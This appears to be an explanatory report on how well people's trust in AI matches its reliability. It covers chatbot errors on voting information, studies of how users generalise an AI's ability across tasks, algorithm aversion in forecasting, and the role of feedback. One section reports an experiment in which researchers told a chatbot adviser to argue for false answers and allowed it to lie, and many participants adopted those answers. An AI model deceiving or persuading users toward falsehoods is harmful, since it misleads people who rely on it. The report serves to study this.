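The companies' replies show why it matters which version a tester uses. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the public website. If so, inactive safeguards do not explain Claude's results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. If it had, the October figure for Copilot is out of date, though still accurate for that month.

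An error rate of 14% is high for this task because voters have such a good alternative. The local election office, which sets or administers the rules, can tell them the registration deadline for free in a few minutes. The chatbot would compare better with a neighbour's memory, but few people have to choose between those two. An error that makes a voter arrive a day late also does more harm than one that makes them arrive a day early, because only the early voter can come back.

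Voters usually need more than one fact. If each answer had a 14% chance of being wrong and the errors were unrelated, someone who asked where to vote, when the polls close and what identification to bring would have a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Errors probably cluster, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the real chance is likely somewhat lower.

These findings don't show that voters trust chatbots too much. The AP-NORC figure measures whether people use AI or plan to, not whether they believe it, and some of them may check what they read. It also covers candidates and ballot issues, while the test covered logistics, and a chatbot could summarise a candidate's record well but give the wrong polling hours.

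Polls about AI and information in general do not measure how much people trust AI answers about voting. In a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% expected AI to have a negative effect on the accuracy of news and information online, and 12% expected a positive one. Many respondents may have been thinking of fake videos rather than a chatbot's answer about a voter registration deadline.

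### Why the two percentages cannot be subtracted

The share of people who trust an AI can't be compared directly with the share of cases it gets right. If 60% of people say they trust an AI that is right 90% of the time, the 30-point gap doesn't measure how much people under-trust it.

The percentage of people who trust an AI doesn't show whether they judge its reliability correctly. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and 60% of people in a survey trust it. Everyone surveyed might correctly believe that it is 90% accurate, while four in ten want at least 95% before they will call it trustworthy. Or 60% might think that it never makes mistakes and 40% that it is always wrong, in which case everyone has misjudged it. Driving has the additional problem that Waymo's 85% is a reduction in crashes compared with human drivers, not an accuracy rate.

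None of the surveys of these four fields asked people how many cases out of 100 a named product would get right, so the verdicts in the table are judgements of whether trust is too high or too low, not of how far off it is.

| Field and use | What people think or do | How the AI performs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: asking a chatbot about one's own symptoms | 95% of health users find chatbots at least somewhat helpful | People using chatbots did no better than people without them | Probably over-trusted, though the trial used older models and "helpful" may not mean accurate |
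| Medicine: AI diagnosing from a well-prepared case | 60% are uncomfortable with it, and 31% expect AI to be better than professionals in ten years | More accurate than the doctors in two studies | Probably under-trusted on accuracy, though neither study compared it with specialist teams |
| Driving | 13% would trust riding in a self-driving car | Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers | Probably under-trusted where Waymo operates, and undecidable for other cars and places |
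| Weather: forecasters | The National Hurricane Center ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools | Up to 30% more accurate than official forecasts on storm paths | Perhaps slightly under-trusted on paths, on the evidence of part of a season |
| Weather: the public | About three-quarters accept at least a small role for AI | As above | Undecidable, because accepting a role is not a belief about accuracy |
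| Voting information | 21% used or planned to use AI to learn about candidates or ballot issues | 14% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated | Undecidable, because the figures cover different questions and use does not show belief |

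## How people guess an AI's ability on one task from another

People use the same chatbot to edit letters, plan trips and answer medical questions. Nobody can test it on every task, so people see it do a few and guess how well it will do others. They judge each other the same way, and it usually works. For example, a colleague who can do calculus can almost certainly do arithmetic. The same reasoning can fail with an AI, which may handle a hard task and then get an easier one wrong.

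*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows why it matters to guess well by comparing a user who relies on an AI for every task with one who knows how reliable it is on each. Suppose using a chatbot gains someone £10 on each of three tasks and loses them £15 on each of two others. They gain nothing if they use it for all five, but £30 if they use it only for the first three. People who have to guess will usually gain an amount between these, but they can lose money if they guess badly enough.

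### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests.

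For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would lead people to do so. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. It predicted, for instance, that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not change how well people expected the AI to do arithmetic. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

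People who did generalise were sometimes wrong. The model Llama-2 correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, but answered incorrectly when asked which act was clearly wrong, stabbing someone in the heart or taking a son's games away as a punishment. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that it would get the second question right.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such mistakes can make a more capable model worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model can do only arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do any mathematics. If the user has ten questions of each kind, they give the first model only the ten arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. They give the second model all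 thirty, and it answers twenty correctly and ten wrongly. The second model is worse for this user if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored each model by how well people's expectations matched its right and wrong answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When wrong answers counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392.

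This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse for cautious users. The margin is small, and the expectations were BERT's estimates of what people would believe, not answers from people who had seen these models. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. On average, people would have given either model's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The score also leaves out how many wrong answers a model gives. If GPT-4 made half as many mistakes as Alpaca and people believed both models' mistakes about equally often, it would mislead people about half as often.

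All eight models are now old, and people have gained experience with chatbots since the survey, so researchers would need to repeat it to learn whether the result still holds. A study of mathematics problems also found that people's expectations did not match an AI's performance, but it did not test whether the mismatch was worse for more capable models.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

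In that study, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume an AI will struggle with whatever people struggle with. They call this human projection and describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

If λ is 1, a person judges how hard a task is for the AI entirely by how hard it is for people, and if λ is 0, they judge it correctly. People then draw conclusions about the AI as they would about a student. They take solving a hard problem as strong evidence of ability and failing an easy one as strong evidence against it.

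Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it missed about a fifth at every level of difficulty. A problem's difficulty for people therefore barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

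In one study, 911 people were paid for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's performance. Their predictions fell by 3.2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in difficulty. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. Their average prediction was 80%, close to the true 82%, so their trust was about right overall, but it was too high on easy problems and too low on hard ones. When a separate group predicted how other people would do, their predictions fell about twice as steeply.

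Participants next saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. The estimates imply that seeing it solve one of the hardest problems raised predictions by about 13 points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered predictions by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

A further experiment tested whether people would learn the true pattern from practice. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. People answered 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each kind correctly. Participants then chose who would answer ten more problems of each kind.

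| Who answers the easy problems | Who answers the hard problems | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People | AI | 14.4 |
| AI | AI | 13.2 |
| People | People | 10.1 |
| AI | People | 8.9 |

Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half worked with the same AI, presented as a "black box". Of those working with Morgan, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% with the black box. More participants made the best choice with the black box (73%) than with Morgan (55%).

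Making an AI seem less human may therefore help people notice where it is weak. But the evidence comes from only 117 people, and the researchers had told them which problems were at grade-school level and which at high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people without those labels, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI both kinds of problem, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Giving the AI both kinds was also a fairly small mistake, resulting in 1.2 fewer correct answers out of 20. And in the researchers' theory, someone who projects fully never settles on splitting the work, yet more than half of the participants did, even with Morgan. Most people seem to project only partly, or to stop after enough practice.

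### Odd mistakes

People may also judge a mistake by whether a person might have made it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website for parents. The chatbot matches each question to a set of human-checked answers, so most of its failures are good answers to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while a comparison of baby food brands is a much stranger one, though both are equally useless to the parent.

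The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with the chatbot, three useful and two useless. They randomly assigned each parent to see either understandable or strange failures. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless. The strange failures reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones, and lowered estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen strange failures, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones.

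Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot. The relative difference is large, but its size is very uncertain because these percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people. The effect on which link people chose is better established.

Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as misguided because the chatbot is usually accurate and matches texts differently than a person does. The reaction does seem excessive for this chatbot, but the participants did not know how it worked, and the experiment cannot show whether chatbots that make strange mistakes are generally less reliable than those that make understandable ones.

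### Carrying a belief to the next task

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked people's beliefs about an AI as they moved between tasks. In the preregistered experiment, 240 US adults used what appeared to be one AI to find grammar errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about images, in random order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. They chose these figures to make the tasks clearly different, not to describe real chatbots.

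Each task had ten rounds, for a total of 7,200 rounds. In each round, participants answered a question themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. They also made this estimate before each task began.

Participants carried part of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of a task, their first estimate for the next task was 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. Suppose two people finish the grammar task, one thinking that the AI is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. These results imply that, before seeing it plan a trip, the first person will expect it to be 12 to 17 points more accurate at travel planning than the second person will, even though its true accuracy on that task is 60%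 for both.

Some of this link may exist because certain people trust any AI more, whatever they have just seen. The main analysis adjusts for lasting differences between people, which may be why its estimate is lower, but it includes only two task changes per person. The researchers also report that the AI's true accuracy on the previous task predicted people's starting estimate for the next task, but only when the analysis left out what people had come to believe. Because the task order was random, this supports real carry-over, and it suggests that the carry-over works through people's impressions of the AI's performance.

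Biswas and colleagues found that people were slow to correct wrong starting beliefs. When participants saw new evidence, they changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, required. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. After one mistake, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to 63%, but a change half as large would leave it at 66.5%.

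### Expecting AI to choose as people do

Some tasks have no right answer, such as deciding how much to give a stranger or how much risk to take. Anyone who hands such a decision to an AI has to guess whether it will choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested these guesses. In January 2025, 300 US adults made nine decisions about tokens worth real money, then predicted what an AI would choose on average when deciding for a user. They earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of GPT-4o's choices.

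The table shows four of the decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
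| Tokens to bet, out of 200, with a 50% chance of winning 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. For the bet of up to 100 tokens, people expected the AI to take more risk than they did, but it took far less.

People also expected the AI to share their tastes. Participants who gave a stranger 10 more tokens than others predicted, on average, that the AI would give about 3.5 more. People's generosity also predicted their guesses about a giving decision they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer. Experience with AI did not noticeably reduce this tendency or make predictions more accurate.

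Another 300 people predicted other people's choices. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were more accurate. They gave a stranger 20 tokens on average and predicted that others would give 24. Assuming that others are similar to oneself leads to smaller errors when they really are similar.

GPT-4o is no longer a current model, and in this experiment it answered without reasoning step by step and had no information about the user. A newer AI that has information about its user's preferences might make choices much closer to the user's own. People's tendency to expect an AI to share their tastes may remain a problem for longer, because if a cautious person and a risk-taker each expect the same AI to choose as they would, at least one of them is wrong.

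He and colleagues also use a mathematical model to show that a better AI can leave such people worse off. Suppose someone expects an AI's choices to miss their ideal by only half as much as they really do. Deciding alone, this person misses their ideal by 6 points. If the AI misses by 14, they expect it to miss by 7 and decide for themselves. If an update reduces the AI's miss to 10, they expect 5 and hand over the decision, so their result worsens from 6 to 10. In Vafa and colleagues' calculus example, a real improvement also leads the user to rely on the AI for too much.

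### When the guess is reasonable

According to Dreyfuss and Raux, human projection is reasonable if an AI's mistakes become more common as problems get harder for people. Most users know little about how the AI works, and treating it like a person lets them learn from a few examples.

Some carry-over between tasks can be reasonable too. Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational person would start afresh with each task. But if AIs that do well on one task also tend to do well on another, seeing an AI do the first is evidence about the second. If scores vary by about the same amount on both tasks, the best simple guess is:

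expected score on the new task = average AI's score on the new task + r × (this AI's score on the old task − average AI's score on the old task)

Here r is the correlation between AIs' scores on the two tasks. If r is 0, people should carry nothing over from one task to the other, and if it is 0.3, they should carry over 3 points in every 10. The experiment therefore shows that people carry beliefs over, but not that they carry over too much with real AIs.

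The formula also uses the average AI's score on the new task. Users usually don't know that average, so they may expect the score they have already seen. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* did much better on mathematics than on images, so a user who expected the same score on both would be wrong even if the best models at one were also the best at the other.

Exams for people rely on a similar inference. A few questions can show that a student understands a concept because students who misunderstand it tend to make predictable mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such exams are valid for AI only if AI misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. The paper found that models often passed the usual test of a concept without understanding it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that can correctly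 define a metaphor but is poor at judging whether a text contains one.

A user can test the AI on two tasks to see whether success on one predicts success on the other. Suppose an AI defines 90 of 100 concepts correctly and can apply 63 of those 90. If it can also apply 7 of the 10 it defines wrongly, it can apply 70% of the concepts in each group, so a correct definition is no evidence that it can apply the concept. If it could apply only 1 of those 10, a correct definition would be good evidence.

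If an AI fails easy questions about as often as hard ones, as ChatGPT 3.5 did in mathematics, its success on a hard problem does not show that it can be trusted with easy ones. It is also a warning sign when an AI answers a question correctly and then fails a close variant. Both patterns can appear in an AI with high average accuracy, so a user who checks only the average will miss them.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes replacing intuition with measurement. An evaluator measures an AI's capabilities, lists how much of each a job requires, and predicts that the AI will fail if the job requires more than it has. This could help with jobs that nobody has tested, provided the list includes everything the job requires. For example, a clinic that wants a chatbot to sort referral letters might list reading and medical knowledge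 but forget that some letters arrive as blurred scans.

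## What people learn from seeing an AI succeed or fail

People who have never seen an AI do a task can only guess how well it will do. Using the AI should bring their trust closer to its reliability, but two sets of experiments, published eleven years apart, show how this can go wrong. In one, people who saw a good forecasting model make errors turned to a worse forecaster. In the other, people kept believing an AI that had been wrong every time, because nobody had told them it was wrong.

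### Betting on a model after watching it

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies in which people forecast real outcomes from real data. In three of them, people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They read facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted the student's percentile on a measure that combined grades, success at work and respect from classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts.

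Four of the studies randomly assigned people to one of four conditions. One group made a series of forecasts and saw how each turned out, one saw the model's forecasts and the outcomes, one did both, and a control group did neither. Study 2 put everyone in the condition with both. The series had 15 forecasts in the admissions task and 10 in the airline task. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human forecasts were the participant's own in every study except Study 4, where they came from someone who had taken part in Study 1.

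| Study | Participants | Task | Average bonus from the model's forecasts | Average bonus from the human's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Admissions | $1.78 | $1.38 |
| 2 | 206 | Admissions | $1.77 | $1.09 |
| 3a | 410 | Airlines | $0.48 | $0.31 |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airlines | $0.49 | $0.30 |
| 4 | 354 | Admissions | $1.79 | $1.38 |

The model was more accurate than people in every study. People made 15% to 29% more error than the model in the admissions task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. Participants who chose the human gave up about a fifth to two-fifths of the bonus they could have expected from the model.

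*Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data from Study 3b, gives the number of people who chose the model in each condition.

| What participants had seen | Share who chose the model in Study 3b |
|---|---|
| No forecasts | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 42% (106 of 255) |

Of the people who had not seen the model perform, 57% chose it, so they had no general dislike of algorithms. Seeing it perform reduced the share to 43%. Both figures combine the conditions in pairs. Seeing their own errors did not make people less likely to bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in the other three studies that varied what people saw.

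The 42% is the most surprising figure, because these people saw both sets of forecasts and could compare them. Across the five studies, 83% of the people in this condition had seen the model do better than the human. Even those who had were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in Study 3a that difference could have been due to chance.

### Whether people judge a machine's errors more harshly

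Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model's results clearly lowered confidence in it in three of the four studies, and lowered it less in Study 3a. Seeing the human's results clearly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4.

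Study 4 was also the only one where the human was a stranger. Confidence in the stranger was 0.32 points lower among people who had watched only the stranger, and confidence in the model was 0.44 points lower among people who had watched only the model. Some of the leniency in the other studies may therefore have come from people judging themselves. But among people who had watched both, confidence was only 0.14 points lower for the stranger and 0.43 lower for the model, so leniency towards oneself does not seem to explain the whole effect.

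People also began by overestimating both the model and themselves. In Study 1, the control group expected the model to come within 5 percentiles of the right answer 47% of the time and expected to do so themselves 37% of the time. The bonuses, which paid a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came this close, imply that the true rates were about 18% and 14%. People who had watched only the model put its rate at 28%, which was still too high but much closer. Watching the model therefore made their trust in it more accurate, even though it also led them to make a worse choice.

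People's bets got worse because they depended on how people compared the model with the human. Those who had watched both forecasters expected the model to come close 37% of the time and themselves 32%. These estimates favored the model, but most people who had seen it perform bet on the human. Across the five studies, so did most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters.

Dietvorst later explained, according to Chicago Booth, that people treat human judgment as the default. They judge an algorithm by whether it meets some accuracy target, although the useful question is whether it is more accurate than they are. A model that is off by 22 percentiles on average would miss almost any target, but it is still more accurate than a person who is off by 27.

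Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In Study 1, however, people's average error was about 27 percentiles in both the practice forecasts and the forecasts that counted for the bonus. They showed no average improvement, which would have been a good reason to forgive a person's error and not a machine's.

### Later tests

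Study 3b repeated Study 3a with more than twice as many people. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it because some similar studies done before Study 3a had given weaker results. The reanalysis of Study 3b's data reproduced the original paper's figures, which confirms the calculations but can't show whether new participants would behave the same way. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people also relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err.

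Other researchers have not found the effect. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) had young adults tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. Participants cared about returns and had no strong preference about who earned them. After an error, they did not lose confidence in the algorithm any faster than in the fund manager. They were slow to switch to the algorithm, but Germann and Merkle attribute this to the difficulty of telling skill from luck. The human was a fund manager rather than the participant, which removes one source of leniency, although Study 4 had removed it too.

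In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), people used an algorithm more as they saw more of its results. In each of 40 rounds, 143 German students either predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, or let an algorithm predict it. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time, and they earned 50 cents for each correct prediction. After every round they saw the outcome, their earnings so far, and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm. They used the algorithm for 25% of predictions in the first five rounds and 51% in the last five. Nearly all the increase came in the first 20 rounds.

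Unlike Dietvorst's participants, these students knew the algorithm's accuracy from the start, so its errors were not a disappointment, and they saw after each round whether ignoring it had made their prediction worse. These differences could explain the result. But Filiz and colleagues had no group without feedback, so some of the increase may have come from students getting tired of predicting. Half of the final decisions still went against the algorithm. Someone who used it in half the rounds and guessed in the rest would be right about 60% of the time.

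People can also react too little to errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults were shown ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed one, three or five times. Participants then wrote their own requests and bid for the chance to use the tool, which earned them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

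Going from one failure in ten to five in ten reduces the chance of success by 40 percentage points, which is worth 20 cents when the reward is 50 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because people may have expected success to depend partly on how well they wrote the request. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux had found that failing an easy mathematics problem lowered people's predictions more than failing a hard one.

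Together, these experiments don't support a general rule that people abandon machines after seeing them fail. Dietvorst's result is solid when people must choose, after a short series of forecasts, to rely entirely on either a model with a modest record or a human forecaster. People may be more forgiving when they can adjust the model's forecasts.

### Advisers that argue for an answer

A forecasting model gives a number, but a chatbot also explains its answer and replies to objections. Jones and colleagues studied how people's reliance on a chatbot adviser changes with its track record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question asks whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down (it goes down) when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. Participants then discussed five of the questions with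 an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. In Experiment 4, some participants had another participant as their adviser instead of the AI.

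| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adopted its answer after it was always right | After it was right half the time | After it was always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

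People who received feedback relied more on an AI that had been right. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had never been wrong. The difference between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 could be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have either a conversation or a one-line hint. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, with about 125 students each.

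The figures for the first two experiments are higher partly because the last conversation was about a question the participant was unsure about. In Experiment 1, about 40% would have switched by chance, so the 61% who followed an AI with four known errors is less extreme than it looks. In Experiment 3, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and only about 3% would have switched by chance.

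The AI's answer to that last question in Experiment 3 was always wrong, so the 67% who followed it after a perfect record over-relied on the AI, giving up a correct answer for a false one. Their mistake was understandable, because they had just learned from feedback that the AI was right on all four earlier questions and that they had been wrong on two of them despite being very confident. They could not tell from that record that the AI's next answer would be false.

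People's opinions of the AI changed more than their behaviour did. In Experiment 1, participants who had seen the AI fail every time rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its last answer. In Experiment 2, without feedback, people reported that the always-right AI had made fewer false claims than the other two, but they followed all three about equally. Participants were also unsure whether a bad adviser was making honest errors or had instructions to mislead them. This matters because an adviser who makes honest errors about physics may still be reliable on another subject, while one who is lying may not be.

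### Human advisers and the pull of the truth

Experiment 4 compared AI and human advisers. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Even in the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, 83% of people adopted the AI's answer when the AI disagreed with them, while 50% adopted the human's when the human disagreed.

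The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers told them which answer to defend, whether or not they believed it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's and often contained factual errors, even when they were defending the right answer. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. So the comparison shows that people rely more on an AI than on an untrained stranger, but not that they would choose an AI over a physics teacher.

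An AI's record also influenced people more than a human's did. When advisers were right half the time, the AI's success at persuading people who disagreed with it fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while the human's fell from 50% to 45%. This fits Dietvorst's view that people react more strongly to a machine's errors. However, the AI started so far ahead that it was still at least as persuasive as the human at the end.

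Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, a perfect record raised the AI's success only from 83% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are not quite comparable, because the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. From a fairer starting point of 74%, the increase to 90% was statistically significant, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Trust can therefore grow a little, but it starts too high to grow much.

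The AI had only a limited advantage when it defended true answers rather than false ones. If false answers were much harder to defend, people could learn to distrust a bad adviser without anyone telling them the truth. Across the first and last conversations in all the experiments, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The advantage was about 1 percentage point for someone 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points for someone 90% confident.

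People usually ask an AI about things they don't already know, where this protection is weakest. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy in these experiments, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade.

Even people who resisted the AI's false claims did not come to distrust it. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, the AI persuaded 81% of participants who received no feedback when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet those who had resisted the falsehoods were just as easy to persuade at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answer to keep it, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

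These conditions were difficult for the participants. The AI was trying to persuade them, and an assistant that expressed doubt might have made them more cautious. Nobody paid them for correct answers, and they had only five short conversations. Still, the lack of learning without feedback may well extend to ordinary use. Few real chatbots are wrong every time, but one that is wrong less often gives its users fewer errors to notice.

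### How the two sets of results fit together

In both sets of experiments, many people trusted the machine before seeing it perform and relied on it less after seeing it fail. Relying on it less was a mistake in Dietvorst's studies, where the model was still better than the alternative, but correct in those of Jones and colleagues, where the AI had been wrong four times. An error is therefore a reason to trust an AI less, but a reason to stop using it only if something else makes fewer or less serious errors.

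The experiments also differ in ways that affect how much trust people lose. Nobody can predict a student's career closely, so people in Dietvorst's admissions task saw the model miss by about 23 percentiles on average. Jones and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, so a good adviser could be right every time. Dietvorst's participants mostly compared the model with themselves and chose one forecaster for all the forecasts that counted, while participants in the study by Jones and colleagues could accept or reject each answer separately.

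The form of the advice also matters. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a line stating which answer the AI said was correct, instead of having a conversation with it. These hints persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%. Dietvorst's model was more like the hints, because it gave a number with no argument to explain its misses. However, feedback had a similar effect on hints. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint after four correct ones, and 6% did after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

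### What a task lets its users learn

Whether experience will correct people's trust in an AI depends on whether they learn the right answer, how soon, and in which cases. Jones and colleagues point out that the quick, clear feedback in their experiments may be unusual. The results of financial, dietary or career advice can take years to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons besides a chatbot's advice on the covering letter, and some historical, personal or political questions are never settled.

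| Task | When the user learns the right answer | What the user may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a hurricane's path | Within days | Very little, since everyone sees where the storm went |
| Choosing a route to work | On arrival | How long the other route would have taken |
| Checking a voter registration deadline | On trying to register, perhaps too late | Whether the answer was wrong, if the voter registered early |
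| Choosing whom to hire | After months of work | How the rejected applicants would have done |
| Choosing investments | After years, mixed with luck | How much of the result was due to the advice |
| Interpreting a quarrel with a friend | Often never | Whether another reading was right |

Even with fast feedback, people may need many cases to learn whether an algorithm is better than they are. Suppose an algorithm is right 70% of the time, as in the share price experiment, and a person guesses by tossing a coin. After five rounds, the person has about a 36% chance of having done at least as well as the algorithm. After 40 rounds, that chance falls to about 4%. An investor who reviews a fund once a year would need 40 years to see that many rounds.

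Feedback on only some cases can be worse than slow feedback, because it may mislead. Suppose a clinic's software sorts photographs of moles from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer. It refers 100 patients to a doctor, 40 of whom have cancer, and tells the other 900, 10 of whom have cancer, that they can wait. The software is right in 930 cases, or 93%. But the doctor examines only the 100 referrals and finds that 60 were harmless, so the software seems to be wrong more often than right.

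The doctor may conclude that the software is too cautious and start to ignore its referrals, even though its most dangerous errors are among the patients the doctor never sees. The clinic could look for these errors by examining a random sample of those 900 patients. The sample would have to be large, because a sample of 90 would include none of the ten missed cancers about one time in three.

Even complete feedback may not change what people do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail: people's stated beliefs do not change, they change in the right direction but too little, or they change while reliance stays the same. The clinic can tell these apart by recording how accurate staff think the software is and how often they follow it, both before and after they see the results. If the software is right 93% of the time and a nurse's estimate rises from 60%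 to 65%, the nurse has learned too little from the results. If the estimate rises to 93% but the nurse overrides the software as often as before, more accuracy figures are unlikely to help.

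## Whether people can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 80 right. A person follows it on 70 of those 80 questions and on 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. They follow it 85% of the time, which is close to its accuracy, but they get only 75 questions right, the 70 where they followed a right answer and the 5 where they overrode a wrong one. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have gotten 80 right.

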